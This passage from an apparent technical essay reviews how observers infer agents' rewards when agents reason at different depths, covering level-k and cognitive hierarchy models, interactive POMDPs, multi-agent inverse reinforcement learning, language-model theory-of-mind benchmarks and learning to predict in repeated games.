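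| What the observer assumes | Hunter's estimate of $p$ | Inferred value of a stag |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 50% | 4.00 |
| Level 2 in a cognitive hierarchy, $\tau = 1.5$, with logit responses | 41% | 4.83 |
| Level 2 | 39% | 5.11 |
| Level 3 | 36% | 5.52 |
| Level 4 | 35% | 5.72 |
| Logit equilibrium | 27% | 7.44 |

As the level rises, the level-k answers approach 6 rather than the equilibrium answer, $v = 7.44$, because the equilibrium that fits the data is unstable. At $v = 7.44$ there are three logit equilibria, in which hunters choose stag about 9%, 27% or 99% of the time, and the data fit the 27% one. From there, if each hunter became slightly more willing to hunt stag, the other's response would move further in the same direction. Step-by-step reasoning that starts from a random partner also moves away from this equilibrium and ends up at 99%.

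When a game has several logit equilibria, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, follow the usual convention of selecting the one that can be reached by raising $\lambda$ smoothly from zero. At $v = 7.44$ this is the equilibrium with 99% stag. An observer who adopted this convention would find that no stag value explains the hunter's behavior.

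The assumed level-0 policy affects the inferred value of $v$ even more than the assumed level does. If level-0 hunters choose stag a quarter of the time instead of half, a level-1 hunter's behaviour implies $v = 8$. If they always choose stag, perhaps because it offers the highest payoff, the same behaviour implies $v = 2$, and a hunter with that payoff would prefer hare whatever the partner did. If they always choose hare, no value of $v$ fits the behaviour, because a level-1 hunter would then choose stag only 5% of the time however much a stag was worth.

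Different combinations of assumed precision $\lambda$ and level can also give similar estimates of the stag's value. From the same data, an observer would infer a value of 5 for a level-1 hunter with $\lambda = 2$ and 5.11 for a level-2 hunter with $\lambda = 1$.

### Learning rewards and levels from driving data

In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) infer each agent's reward and reasoning level together. Their agents follow the quantal level-k model, and each agent's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Level-0 agents maximise their immediate reward as if the other agents were stationary objects, rather than choosing at random.

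The algorithm starts with a guess at everyone's reward weights $\omega$. From these it computes the level-0 policies, then the level-1 policies that respond to them, and so on up to the highest level allowed. It then works through each recorded interaction, starting with equal probability on every level and updating after each action:

$$P(k \mid \xi_t) \propto \pi_i^k(a_{i,t} \mid s_t;\, \omega)\; P(k \mid \xi_{t-1})$$

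where $\xi_t$ is the recording up to time $t$. Finally, the algorithm changes the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, averaging over the levels according to these probabilities, and starts again with the new weights. Following the gradient requires derivatives of every policy. The algorithm builds these up one level at a time, with a smooth approximation in place of the maximum in the value function.

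Tian and colleagues maximise the average log-probability of the actions, weighted by the updated probabilities of the levels. That average equals the ordinary log-likelihood plus a bonus that grows as the levels become more certain. Their algorithm is therefore slightly biased towards rewards that make the agents' levels look certain. With three levels, the bonus can't exceed $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ per agent per recording, so it should matter only when recordings are short or the evidence is finely balanced.

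Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a zero-sum Pac-Man game and in a nonzero-sum game in which one car has to merge in front of or behind another. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones. They describe comparing methods on these agents as mainly a sanity check, because the agents followed the quantal level-k model that the algorithm assumes.

The more interesting test used recordings of real drivers at a forced merge, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. The reward features were progress, comfort and safety. One baseline assumed that every driver reasons exactly one step deep. A second assigned the roles of leader and follower in advance and let each driver respond to the other's recorded path. Tian and colleagues then used each method's learned rewards to regenerate the test interactions.

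| | Average distance from the real paths | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone one step deep | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

With inferred levels, the merging driver's weights balanced safety, progress and comfort, while the driver already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible, since drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to the other driver. The one-step model gave both drivers weights that favoured safety and comfort. In the example shown, the interaction between its two simulated drivers' policies caused a deadlock, with both holding back until the merging driver ran out of road. The leader-follower model gave the driver in the lane two sets of weights, depending on where training started.

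These results support inferring levels rather than fixing them in advance, but the test set had only 15 interactions, so the gap between 93% and 73% is about three interactions' worth of decisions. The paper's main argument is against equilibrium methods, but neither baseline was one. The drivers' true rewards are also unknown, so the experiment shows that the learned rewards and levels together reproduce driving well, but it provides less evidence about whether the rewards alone are right.

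An observer cannot separate an agent's level from its reward using a single number, like the hunter's 73.1%. They are more likely to succeed with the driving data, because one set of weights has to explain a driver's choices at many speeds and distances. How well this works depends on whether the levels predict different choices in those situations, and on whether real inattentive drivers resemble the level-0 model.

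The method also assumes that a driver's level stays constant during an interaction, but Tian and colleagues noticed in the traffic data that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level in the first moments. It further assumes that drivers know one another's rewards from the start, which is a strong assumption about strangers on a road.

### How many steps do people take?

*A cognitive hierarchy model of games* reports that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many games. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared this model with others on ten pooled sets of experimental data from single-round, two-player games, fitting each model to part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. Quantal level-k predicted best among the established models, ahead of logit equilibrium, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy. All of these behavioural models explained the data better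 than Nash equilibrium did.

For the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, the 99% interval for the mean level was 0.51 to 0.59, about a third of the recommended 1.5. Taken literally, a mean of 0.55 would put 58% of people at level 0. But agents in the original model always give a best response to their beliefs, so the model can only represent a mistake as random play or as reasoning at another level. I suspect that much of the apparent shallowness is ordinary error.

 

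Wright and Leyton-Brown found a related problem with quantal level-k. The parameter values that predicted best didn't match what the parameters were meant to represent, and a simpler model that combined logit responses with a cognitive hierarchy predicted better. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast choices, but it is serious for an observer who infers rewards, because an estimated level that partly reflects some other feature of behaviour will distort the reward inferred alongside it.

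Depth is harder to measure in repeated games. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, every error-free agent from level 1 upwards defects, so an observer can't infer the level from the choice. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) therefore studies reasoning about whole strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the experiment, 394 students each played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners, and each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Before each game, the students chose one of ten strategies. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate answers.

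The stated beliefs matter because two students can choose the same strategy for different reasons. One student might always defect because she expects opponents to play randomly, which is level-1 reasoning. Another might do so because he expects opponents to always defect, which can be level-2 reasoning. Gill and Rosokha matched students to a level if both their beliefs and their choices were close enough to those predicted for that level. They chose the error tolerance that maximised the number of students who fitted exactly one level.

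| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even with stated beliefs, the method placed only 35% of students at a single level in the first game and 40% in the last. Among those it placed, the probability of being level 2 rather than level 1 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game, and 9 points higher for each standard deviation of cognitive ability. Part of the change between games may be learning from experience, since a student who has met many defectors can come to expect defection, as a level-2 reasoner might, without reasoning a step further. The classification also leaves out levels above 2.

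Deeper reasoning didn't make people consistently more or less cooperative. In a wider classification that assigned the "both" group to one level or the other, 84% of level-2 students in the first game chose always to defect when the reward for mutual cooperation was lowest. When it was highest, no level-2 student chose a strategy that starts by defecting. In both cases, the students were responding to what they expected level-1 players to do, but an observer who ignored beliefs might attribute the difference to preferences.

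The research that Gill and Rosokha cite is mixed on whether each person has a fixed level of reasoning, which an observer could measure once and reuse. The distribution of levels in a population tends to be stable across games, with most people at levels 1 and 2. But Hyndman and colleagues found that some individuals kept the same level of belief from game to game while others moved between levels. Alaoui and Penta model depth as a choice, in which people think further when the benefit outweighs the mental effort. If they are right, a person's level depends partly on the stakes, and therefore on the reward that the observer is trying to infer.

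### Revising beliefs as the game unfolds

The standard level-k model has a logical problem in games with many stages. Suppose a level-1 player would open with move A and a level-2 player with move B. A level-3 opponent is certain that the first player is level 2, so it expects B. If the first player chooses A, the opponent has seen a move it considered impossible, and the model gives it no way to revise its belief about the first player's level.

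Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, solve this with the dynamic cognitive hierarchy. Players start with the cognitive hierarchy's beliefs about one another's levels and update them by Bayes' rule after every move. In a two-player game, a level-$k$ player who has seen the history $h$ believes that the other player is level $j < k$ with probability

$$\nu^k(j \mid h) = \frac{f(j)\, P(h \mid j)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)\, P(h \mid l)}$$

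where $P(h \mid j)$ is the probability that a level-$j$ player would have made the other player's moves in $h$. In the example, move A rules out level 2. With $\tau = 1.5$, and a level-0 player choosing A half the time, the opponent now gives a 25% chance to level 0 and a 75% chance to level 1. Since a level-0 player might do anything, no history is impossible. Players also anticipate how everyone's beliefs will change later in the game.

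*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) proposes an alternative solution called strong level-k thinking. After a surprise, a player assumes the other is at the highest level below its own that fits what has happened, so the opponent described above would conclude that the first player is level 1. The paper suggests that this rule may suit unfamiliar situations better, because the dynamic cognitive hierarchy requires players to know the relative numbers of players at lower levels, which they may have to learn from experience.

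When an agent updates its beliefs about its partner, its behaviour can change during a game even though its reward and its own level stay the same. An observer who models the updating can use these changes as evidence. But the dynamic cognitive hierarchy limits what an agent can learn. In a repeated stag hunt with the original payoffs, every level from 1 upwards always hunts hare. An agent who sees its partner hunt stag even once must therefore conclude that the partner is level 0. From then on, it expects the partner to hunt stag half the time, however often the partner actually does so.

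Suppose the partner hunts stag in every round. The agent, now nearly certain of this, gives a logit response at $\lambda = 1$ and hunts stag 73.1% of the time, the rate implied by a stag value of 4. An observer who uses the dynamic cognitive hierarchy for the agent's beliefs would set $p$ to 0.5 and infer a value of 8.

Experiments give Lin and Palfrey's model some support. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In equilibrium, the first player ends the game immediately, but people rarely do. The model predicts that in three of four versions, the game will end earlier if players move in turn than if both commit to a plan at the start. Lin and Palfrey re-examined data from García-Pola and colleagues and found this difference in those three versions but not in the fourth.

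The prediction comes entirely from the level-0 policy. A player with two turns who decides each one by coin toss passes both times with probability one quarter. If the player instead picks at random from three plans (take on the first turn, take on the second, or never take), that probability is one third. Higher-level players respond to this difference and to one another's responses. Battigalli's *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* shows that the difference depends on merging plans that lead to the same play. If the player picks at random from all four combinations of moves for the two turns, the probability is one quarter again.

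Lin tested a similar prediction in the dirty-faces game. Each of two players sees the other's face but not their own, and an announcement tells them if at least one face is dirty. In each period they can wait or claim to be dirty, with a reward for a correct claim and a penalty for a false one. A player who sees a clean face after the announcement can claim immediately. A player who sees a dirty face should wait one period, because the other player also waiting would suggest that they saw a dirty face too. But a level-0 player might wait for no reason, so players at lower levels wait longer before they trust the inference.

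Players behaved differently when they decided period by period than when they chose in advance when to claim, and the difference matched the prediction of the dynamic cognitive hierarchy. This model also fitted both versions significantly better than a logit equilibrium for multistage games, and better than a model in which players draw faulty inferences. However, a player may wait a long time because they dread the penalty for a false claim. The payoffs in the experiment were known, but an observer who had to infer them would again have to decide whether shallow reasoning or a different reward explained the wait.

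### What data would separate depth from reward?

The most direct remedy is to ask the agent what it believes, though this isn't possible with animals or drivers in traffic. If the hunter reports a 39% chance that the partner will choose stag, the observer can put $p = 0.39$ into the formula and get a stag value of about 5.1 without assuming any level of reasoning. Asking can affect the answer and the play that follows, so Gill and Rosokha asked students for their beliefs about the first game only after they had chosen their strategies.

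An experimenter can also control the hunter's belief. If the hunter knows that a machine will choose for the partner by tossing a coin, $p$ is 0.5 whatever the hunter's level. Or the experimenter can raise the value of a hare from 3 to 4 for both hunters. The table shows how often the hunter would then choose hare under three explanations of the original 73%.

| Explanation | Partner's choice is a coin toss | A hare is worth 4 |
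|---|---|---|
| Level 1, stag worth 4 | 73% | 88% |
| Level 2, stag worth 5.11 | 61% | 95% |
| Logit equilibrium, stag worth 7.44 | 33% | 98%, 42% or 4% |

The coin-toss test separates the explanations more clearly than raising the payoff does. Raising the payoff also works only if the hunter's level stays the same, and higher stakes might make the hunter think harder. The coin-toss test doesn't require that assumption, and its main risk is that the hunter behaves differently for some other reason. For example, someone who hunted stag partly for the partner's sake would have less reason to do so for a machine.

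When an observer cannot run experiments, the timing of an agent's reactions gives some evidence. In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, a level-1 agent always believes that everyone else is level 0, while higher-level agents revise their beliefs about others' levels. If a partner's surprising move leaves the available payoffs unchanged but alters what the agent does next, that is evidence against the agent being level 1 with a fixed reward. The observer must still work out whether the agent revised its view of the partner's reasoning or of the partner's goals.

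## What if the agents are still working out one another's goals?

Equilibrium methods and the level-k method that Tian and colleagues applied to drivers both assume that the agents know one another's rewards. People who have just started working together know much less about what their teammates want. They learn by watching one another, and they change their own behaviour as they learn.

Suppose a hunter meets a new partner who may be keen or cautious. Keen partners hunt stag 90% of the time and cautious ones 10%. The hunter first gives each possibility a 50% chance, then updates by Bayes' rule. A stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and $\lambda = 1$. The partner is keen and hunts stag in the first two rounds. An observer who watches many such pairs, but thinks the hunters know from the start that their partners are keen, infers a different value for a stag in each round.

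| Round | Hunter's estimate that the partner will choose stag | How often hunters choose stag | Stag value the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 82% | 57% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 89% | 64% | 4.0 |

The hunters' reward is the same throughout. To get it right, the observer must infer a fixed reward for each agent together with a sequence of changing beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes this joint inference for an agent with goal $g$, beliefs $b_t$ and actions $a_t$ in a world with states $s_t$:

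$$P(g, b_{0:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \propto \sum_{s_{0:T}} P(g)\,P(s_0)\,P(b_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g)\, P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)\, P(b_t \mid s_t)$$

The same goal $g$ has to explain every action, but each action also depends on the agent's belief just before it. The beliefs in this formula are about the state of the world, which can include a teammate's goal as a hidden part. The last factor makes each belief depend on what the agent could have observed. Without it, the observer could explain almost any behaviour under almost any goal by supposing that the agent's beliefs had changed.

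### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives noisy observations and keeps a probability for each possible state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) extends the POMDP to several agents with the interactive POMDP.

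In an interactive POMDP, agent $i$ has beliefs about pairs $(s, m_j)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m_j$ is a model of agent $j$. The model may be as simple as an agent that acts at random. It may also give $j$ a reward, observations and beliefs of its own. Two versions of $j$ with different rewards count as two models, so agent $i$ learns about $j$'s goals in the same way that it learns about the world. After acting and observing $o_i$, it updates its beliefs to

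$$b_i'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, m_j} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, P(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} P(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)\, P(m_j' \mid m_j, a_j, o_j)$$

From left to right, the terms give agent $i$'s predictions of what each model of $j$ would do, how that would change the world, and how likely $i$'s own observation would then be. Agent $j$ has also observed something and revised its beliefs. Agent $i$ doesn't know what $j$ observed, so the final sum averages over the possibilities. The update changes the beliefs inside each model of $j$ but not the reward.

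Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side otherwise. After either agent opens a door, the game again places the tiger behind a random door. Suppose both agents think the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, agent $i$ knows that $j$ thinks this, and both listen. If $i$ hears a growl on the left, it believes there is an 85% chance that the tiger is there and a 74.5% chance that $j$ also heard a growl on the left. The second figure is the probability that both hear correctly, $0.85^2$, plus the probability that both mishear, $0.15^2$.

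These beliefs help $i$ predict what $j$ will do. An agent that treated $j$ as noise in the environment would expect a 10% chance of $j$ opening each door at every step. In a three-step version of the game, $i$ starts with no information about $j$'s beliefs. After hearing one growl on the left and no door, $i$ puts the chances of $j$ opening each door on the next step at about 1% and 2.5%.

If $j$ also models $i$, the updates lead to an infinite regress, and no algorithm can complete them exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the modeling to a finite depth, as level-k models do. At depth 0, an agent treats the other agent as noise. At depth $l$, it considers models of the other agent up to depth $l-1$.

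The amount of computation still grows quickly. With $M$ models at each depth, an agent at depth $l$ has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, which is about 1,000 for ten models and depth three. Each POMDP can be very hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random samples to represent the beliefs at each depth. This reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but not the number of policies an agent has to consider.

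### Inferring rewards from a team that is still learning

To invert an interactive POMDP, an observer would have to search over rewards and nested beliefs at the same time. Wu and colleagues' method, MIRL-ToM, simplifies the search by starting from a short list of candidate reward functions, called profiles. In a rescue team, one profile might reward only treating victims and another only helping teammates.

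In the first phase, the observer works out what each agent could have believed about its teammate at every step. The agent starts with a prior $b(m)$ over the profiles $m$. Each time the teammate takes an action $a$ after history $\zeta$, the belief becomes

$$b'(m) \propto P(a \mid m, \zeta)\; b(m)$$

The second phase applies maximum-entropy IRL to one agent at a time, adjusting that agent's reward weights to bring the simulated feature counts close to the recorded ones. In these simulations, the teammate behaves according to the agent's beliefs about it from the first phase. Because each agent responds to those beliefs, the observer never has to find an equilibrium of the whole game.

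The method requires the right prior as well as the right profiles. Suppose the hunter in the opening example had been 80% sure of meeting a cautious partner. The hunter would then choose stag in the first round with a probability of only 12%, and an observer who assumed an even prior would infer a stag value of about 2.1. Later rounds are better evidence about the reward because by then the hunter has seen enough of the partner that the prior matters little.

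### The rescue task

Wu and colleagues tested MIRL-ToM on a simulated search for victims on a grid. A Medic and an Explorer both search, but only the Medic can treat victims, wait or call for help. To evacuate a victim, both must be in the same place and act at the same time. The observer had 16 recorded trajectories of 25 steps each. In the main experiment the agents knew each other's rewards, but MIRL-ToM did not use this fact.

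The experiment compared four assumptions about what each agent believed of its teammate:

- The agent knew the teammate's true reward.
- The agent was certain that the teammate had the opposite goals.
- The agent updated its beliefs over the true reward, the opposite reward and random behaviour.
- The agent updated its beliefs over random behaviour, a purely task-oriented reward and a purely social one, so the true reward was not on the list.

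Under the second assumption, the weights never converged. An Explorer with opposite goals never takes part in an evacuation, so no weights for the Medic could reproduce the evacuations in the recordings. The table gives the weights for the other three assumptions. Each agent's weights add up to about 1, so the columns are comparable.

| | True weight | True reward known | True reward on the list | True reward not on the list |
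|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medic:** distance to victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Treat | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Call | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| **Explorer:** distance to caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

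Wu and colleagues say that MIRL-ToM can recover the agents' rewards. They acknowledge that the learned weights don't exactly match the true ones, but argue that they capture the relative importance of some features. The table gives this claim limited support. The Medic cared more than three times as much about evacuation as about anything else, yet evacuation didn't get the highest weight in any of the three columns. Waiting, which the Medic barely valued, got about the same weight as evacuation. For the Explorer, evacuation had the highest true weight but got the lowest learned weight when the true reward was on the list.

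The Medic's weights are just as far off when the observer is given the teammate's true reward, so the first phase isn't the main problem. More likely, maximum-entropy IRL could not infer the Medic's reward from its actions along the way. With its true reward, the Medic waited about nine times per trajectory and evacuated about three times. In the trajectory that Wu and colleagues illustrate, it waited when there was no known victim left to treat.

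The match in behaviour was much better. Wu and colleagues summed the differences between the feature counts that the learned rewards produced and those in the recordings. For the Medic, the total was between 4.5 and 7.5. Rerunning the true rewards with new random seeds gave 2.4, and opposite rewards gave 30.6. The Explorer's totals were between 1.3 and 3.1, compared with 2.3 for the true rewards and 14.8 for opposite ones.

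The Medic's individual choices matched less well than its totals. The average divergence between its learned and true action probabilities was 0.10 to 0.13, about half the 0.25 found for opposite rewards. Wu and colleagues point out that this measure also depends on the overall size of the weights, so a difference in priorities may not account for all of the divergence.

A separate test used agents that actually had to learn about each other as they worked, the situation MIRL-ToM is designed for. The totals were again close to the recordings, differing by 2.6 for each agent, but Wu and colleagues report no reward weights for this test. All the agents were simulated, and the method has yet to be tried on people.

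### Planning with a model of a teammate

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, instead use active inference to plan among agents with separate beliefs. In active inference, an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to outcomes it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Their agent keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to its partner. It predicts the partner's next action from the partner's beliefs, works out its own best response, predicts what each of them would then observe, and repeats this for later steps. It ignores unlikely branches to keep the calculation manageable.

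The agent was tested on a grid of nine squares with a partner that had no model of others. In one task, the two start in opposite corners and have to swap places. If the agent has no model of its partner, both head for the central square, collide and get stuck. If it has one, it goes around the centre and both reach their goals. In the other task, both know where one apple is. The agent with a model expects its partner to take that apple, so it searches elsewhere and finds another.

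An observer could easily take both choices as preferences and wrongly conclude that the first agent dislikes the central square and that the second does not want an apple it knows about. However, Pitliya and colleagues study how an agent should plan, not how to infer its reward, and they assume that the agent already knows its partner's goals. They leave statistical comparisons over many runs to later work, so the two tasks illustrate the method more than they show how reliable it is.

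### Using language models to predict behaviour

Planning is hard to compute in realistic settings, especially when agents talk to each other. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *MuMA-ToM*, use a language model instead. Their method, LIMP, is based on an interactive POMDP with two levels. Each hypothesis $H$ about a person combines a belief about the world, a social goal (to help, to hinder or to act independently) and a belief about the other person's goal. LIMP scores it by

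$$P(H \mid \text{record}) \propto P(H) \prod_t P(a_t \mid \text{history}, H)\; P(u_t \mid \text{history}, H)$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action and $u_t$ is what they say. The language model estimates both probabilities. Shi and colleagues found that language models have more trouble recognising a lie than producing one when told what the speaker knows and wants. LIMP makes use of this by asking how likely the words would be under each hypothesis.

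Their benchmark, also called MuMA-ToM, has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 simulated interactions between two people in a home. LIMP scored well below people in the first results, but later methods have closed the gap. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the language model choose which mental states to include and propose hypotheses for them. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present PDDL-Mind, which translates the story into a formal language so that an ordinary program can track where everything is and who has seen it.

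The most accurate method here is PIP-ToM, which Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) present in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did, and uses it to adjust the score of each hypothesis. This is meant to keep facts that only the observer knows from influencing the observer's estimate of what a person believes.

| | All questions | What one person believes about the other's goal |
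|---|---|---|
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 76.6% | 68.7% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| People | 93.5% | 87.1% |

Small differences in this table may mean little. Published scores for GPT-4o alone range from about 42% to 64%, depending on who ran the test and how. The human figure comes from 18 people answering a sample of 90 questions.

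Yi and colleagues argue that such benchmarks mainly test whether a model can follow the story. Their program raised GPT-4o's score from 42% to 89% without reasoning about beliefs. But when they examined 40 of the remaining errors on this and a similar benchmark, 27 were mistakes in reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations.

A bigger limitation for inferring rewards is that the questions provide much of the answer. In one example, John asks where the beer is, Mary says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been helping, or she may have been trying to mislead him and been wrong about where the beer was. The benchmark avoids this ambiguity by fixing two of the three mental states and testing only the third. An observer of real people has to infer all three together. The social goals are also broad categories, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a method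 could recover how much Mary cares about John compared with, say, the beer.

### When the true goal is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates, even if none of them is right. Suppose the hunter still thinks that partners hunt stag either 90% or 10% of the time, but the actual partner does so 60% of the time. After 12 stag choices in 20 rounds, the hunter is 99.98% sure that the partner is keen. Hunting stag then seems worth 3.6, more than a hare, but it is really worth only 2.4. More rounds would make the hunter even more confident.

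Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi name this as an open problem for interactive POMDPs. An agent's beliefs must satisfy absolute continuity to converge on correct predictions, meaning they must give some probability to anything that could really happen. Beliefs can allow every move and still fail this condition. The hunter's beliefs, for example, allow both stag and hare in every round but give zero probability to a long-run rate of 60%.

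An observer with an incomplete list makes a related mistake. Suppose the hunter knows that the partner chooses stag 60% of the time, but the observer thinks the hunter believes it is 90%. The observer will infer a stag value of 2.7 instead of 4. If the hunter really does believe it is 90%, the observer has to use that mistaken figure to infer the reward correctly.

In the rescue task, the learned rewards reproduced behaviour about as well when the true reward was left off the list of candidate profiles as when it was included. But two of the remaining profiles were the task-oriented and social parts of the true reward, so a mixture of them could come close to the teammate's actual behaviour. An observer who doesn't know the agents may not have such good candidates.

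Multiple-choice tests conceal the problem because the right answer is always one of the options. According to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had tested LIMP only with such tests. AutoToM can propose its own hypotheses, but Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that some are irrelevant. It also accepts a model when the answer is certain enough, after a penalty for complexity, so the hunter's 99.98% would score very well.

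A better check is how well the favoured candidate predicts the record in absolute terms. A keen partner would choose stag 12 times or fewer in 20 rounds only about once in 2,400 attempts, so the hunter has good reason to doubt both candidates. Adding a candidate that acts at random also helps. After the same 20 rounds, a hunter who initially considered all three candidates equally likely would be 99.7% sure that the partner was choosing at random. That conclusion is still wrong, but it leads the hunter to expect stag about half the time and to hunt hare, which is the better choice.

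Wu and colleagues suggest adding the learned rewards to the list of profiles and rerunning the method until nothing changes, but they haven't tested this. In the rescue task, it would add a Medic profile that values waiting about as much as evacuating victims. That profile would predict the Medic's behaviour fairly well but would still be wrong about the Medic's goals.

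## Can agents that all learn from one another learn to predict one another?

The hunter in the last section was learning about a partner whose habits never changed. If the partner is learning too, its habits change with its beliefs, and the hunter needs a model of how the partner learns. But the partner is learning about the hunter, so an accurate model would have to include the hunter's own learning. Each time the hunter improves its model, the hunter's behaviour changes, and the partner has something new to learn.

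Matching pennies shows this circularity in a few rounds. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the choices are the same, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose each player expects the other to repeat its last move.

| Round | Matcher expects | Matcher plays | Mismatcher expects | Mismatcher plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Heads | – | Heads | Matcher |
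| 2 | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | Heads | Tails | Matcher |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 5 | Heads | Heads | Tails | Heads | Matcher |

Round 5 repeats round 1, so the players cycle, and each predicts the other correctly half the time. If the matcher notices that the mismatcher always plays the opposite of the matcher's last move, it can win every round by alternating between heads and tails, and the mismatcher's model is wrong every time. When the mismatcher notices the alternation, it starts to win every round, and the matcher's new model is wrong every time.

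In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin. The players then have nothing left to learn, but they also have no reason to keep tossing the coin, because a player who is sure that the other is tossing a coin wins half the time whatever it does.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer gave the best-known positive result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every past move. Each player updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to those beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Game theorists call this condition on initial beliefs a grain of truth. The absolute continuity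 condition in the previous section is weaker but also sufficient.

To see why this works, let $w$ be the prior probability that a player gives to the other's true strategy. The player's forecast is an average over all the strategies it considers, so it never gives a sequence of moves less than $w$ times its true probability. It follows that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, \xi_t)\Big) \leq \log\frac{1}{w}$$

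where $\mu_t$ gives the true probabilities of the other's next move, $\xi_t$ gives the forecast, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The total error over infinitely many rounds is finite, so the error in each round must shrink towards zero. At $w = 1\%$ the limit is 4.6, about as much error as seven rounds of forecasting 50% for a move that is certain. A best response to nearly correct forecasts is nearly a best response to what the others really do.

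The hard part is having a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where this is possible. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also one of these strategies. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

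The example fails if the list of possible strategies also includes copying the other player's last move. A player might defect in the first round because it expects the other to defect, then find that the other cooperated. If it then thinks the other is probably a copier, its best response is to start cooperating, to win back the copier's cooperation. No strategy on the longer list defects first and then switches to cooperation, so the players can end up using strategies that neither of them considered possible.

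### Why optimal play can defeat prediction

Nachbar proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that this conflict arises in many repeated games. In these games, players cannot always learn to predict every strategy in a rich enough set and also have best responses that belong to the set. A set is rich enough, roughly, if whenever it contains a strategy for one player, it also contains simple variations of that strategy for the other.

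The argument is easiest to follow in matching pennies when nobody randomises. Let $b$ be the matcher's best response to its beliefs. A mismatcher could work out what $b$ will do next and play the opposite. This strategy is barely more complicated than $b$, so a set of strategies that includes $b$ should include it too. If the matcher learned to predict this strategy, it would win nearly every round from then on. But the strategy beats $b$ in every round, so the matcher can't learn to predict it.

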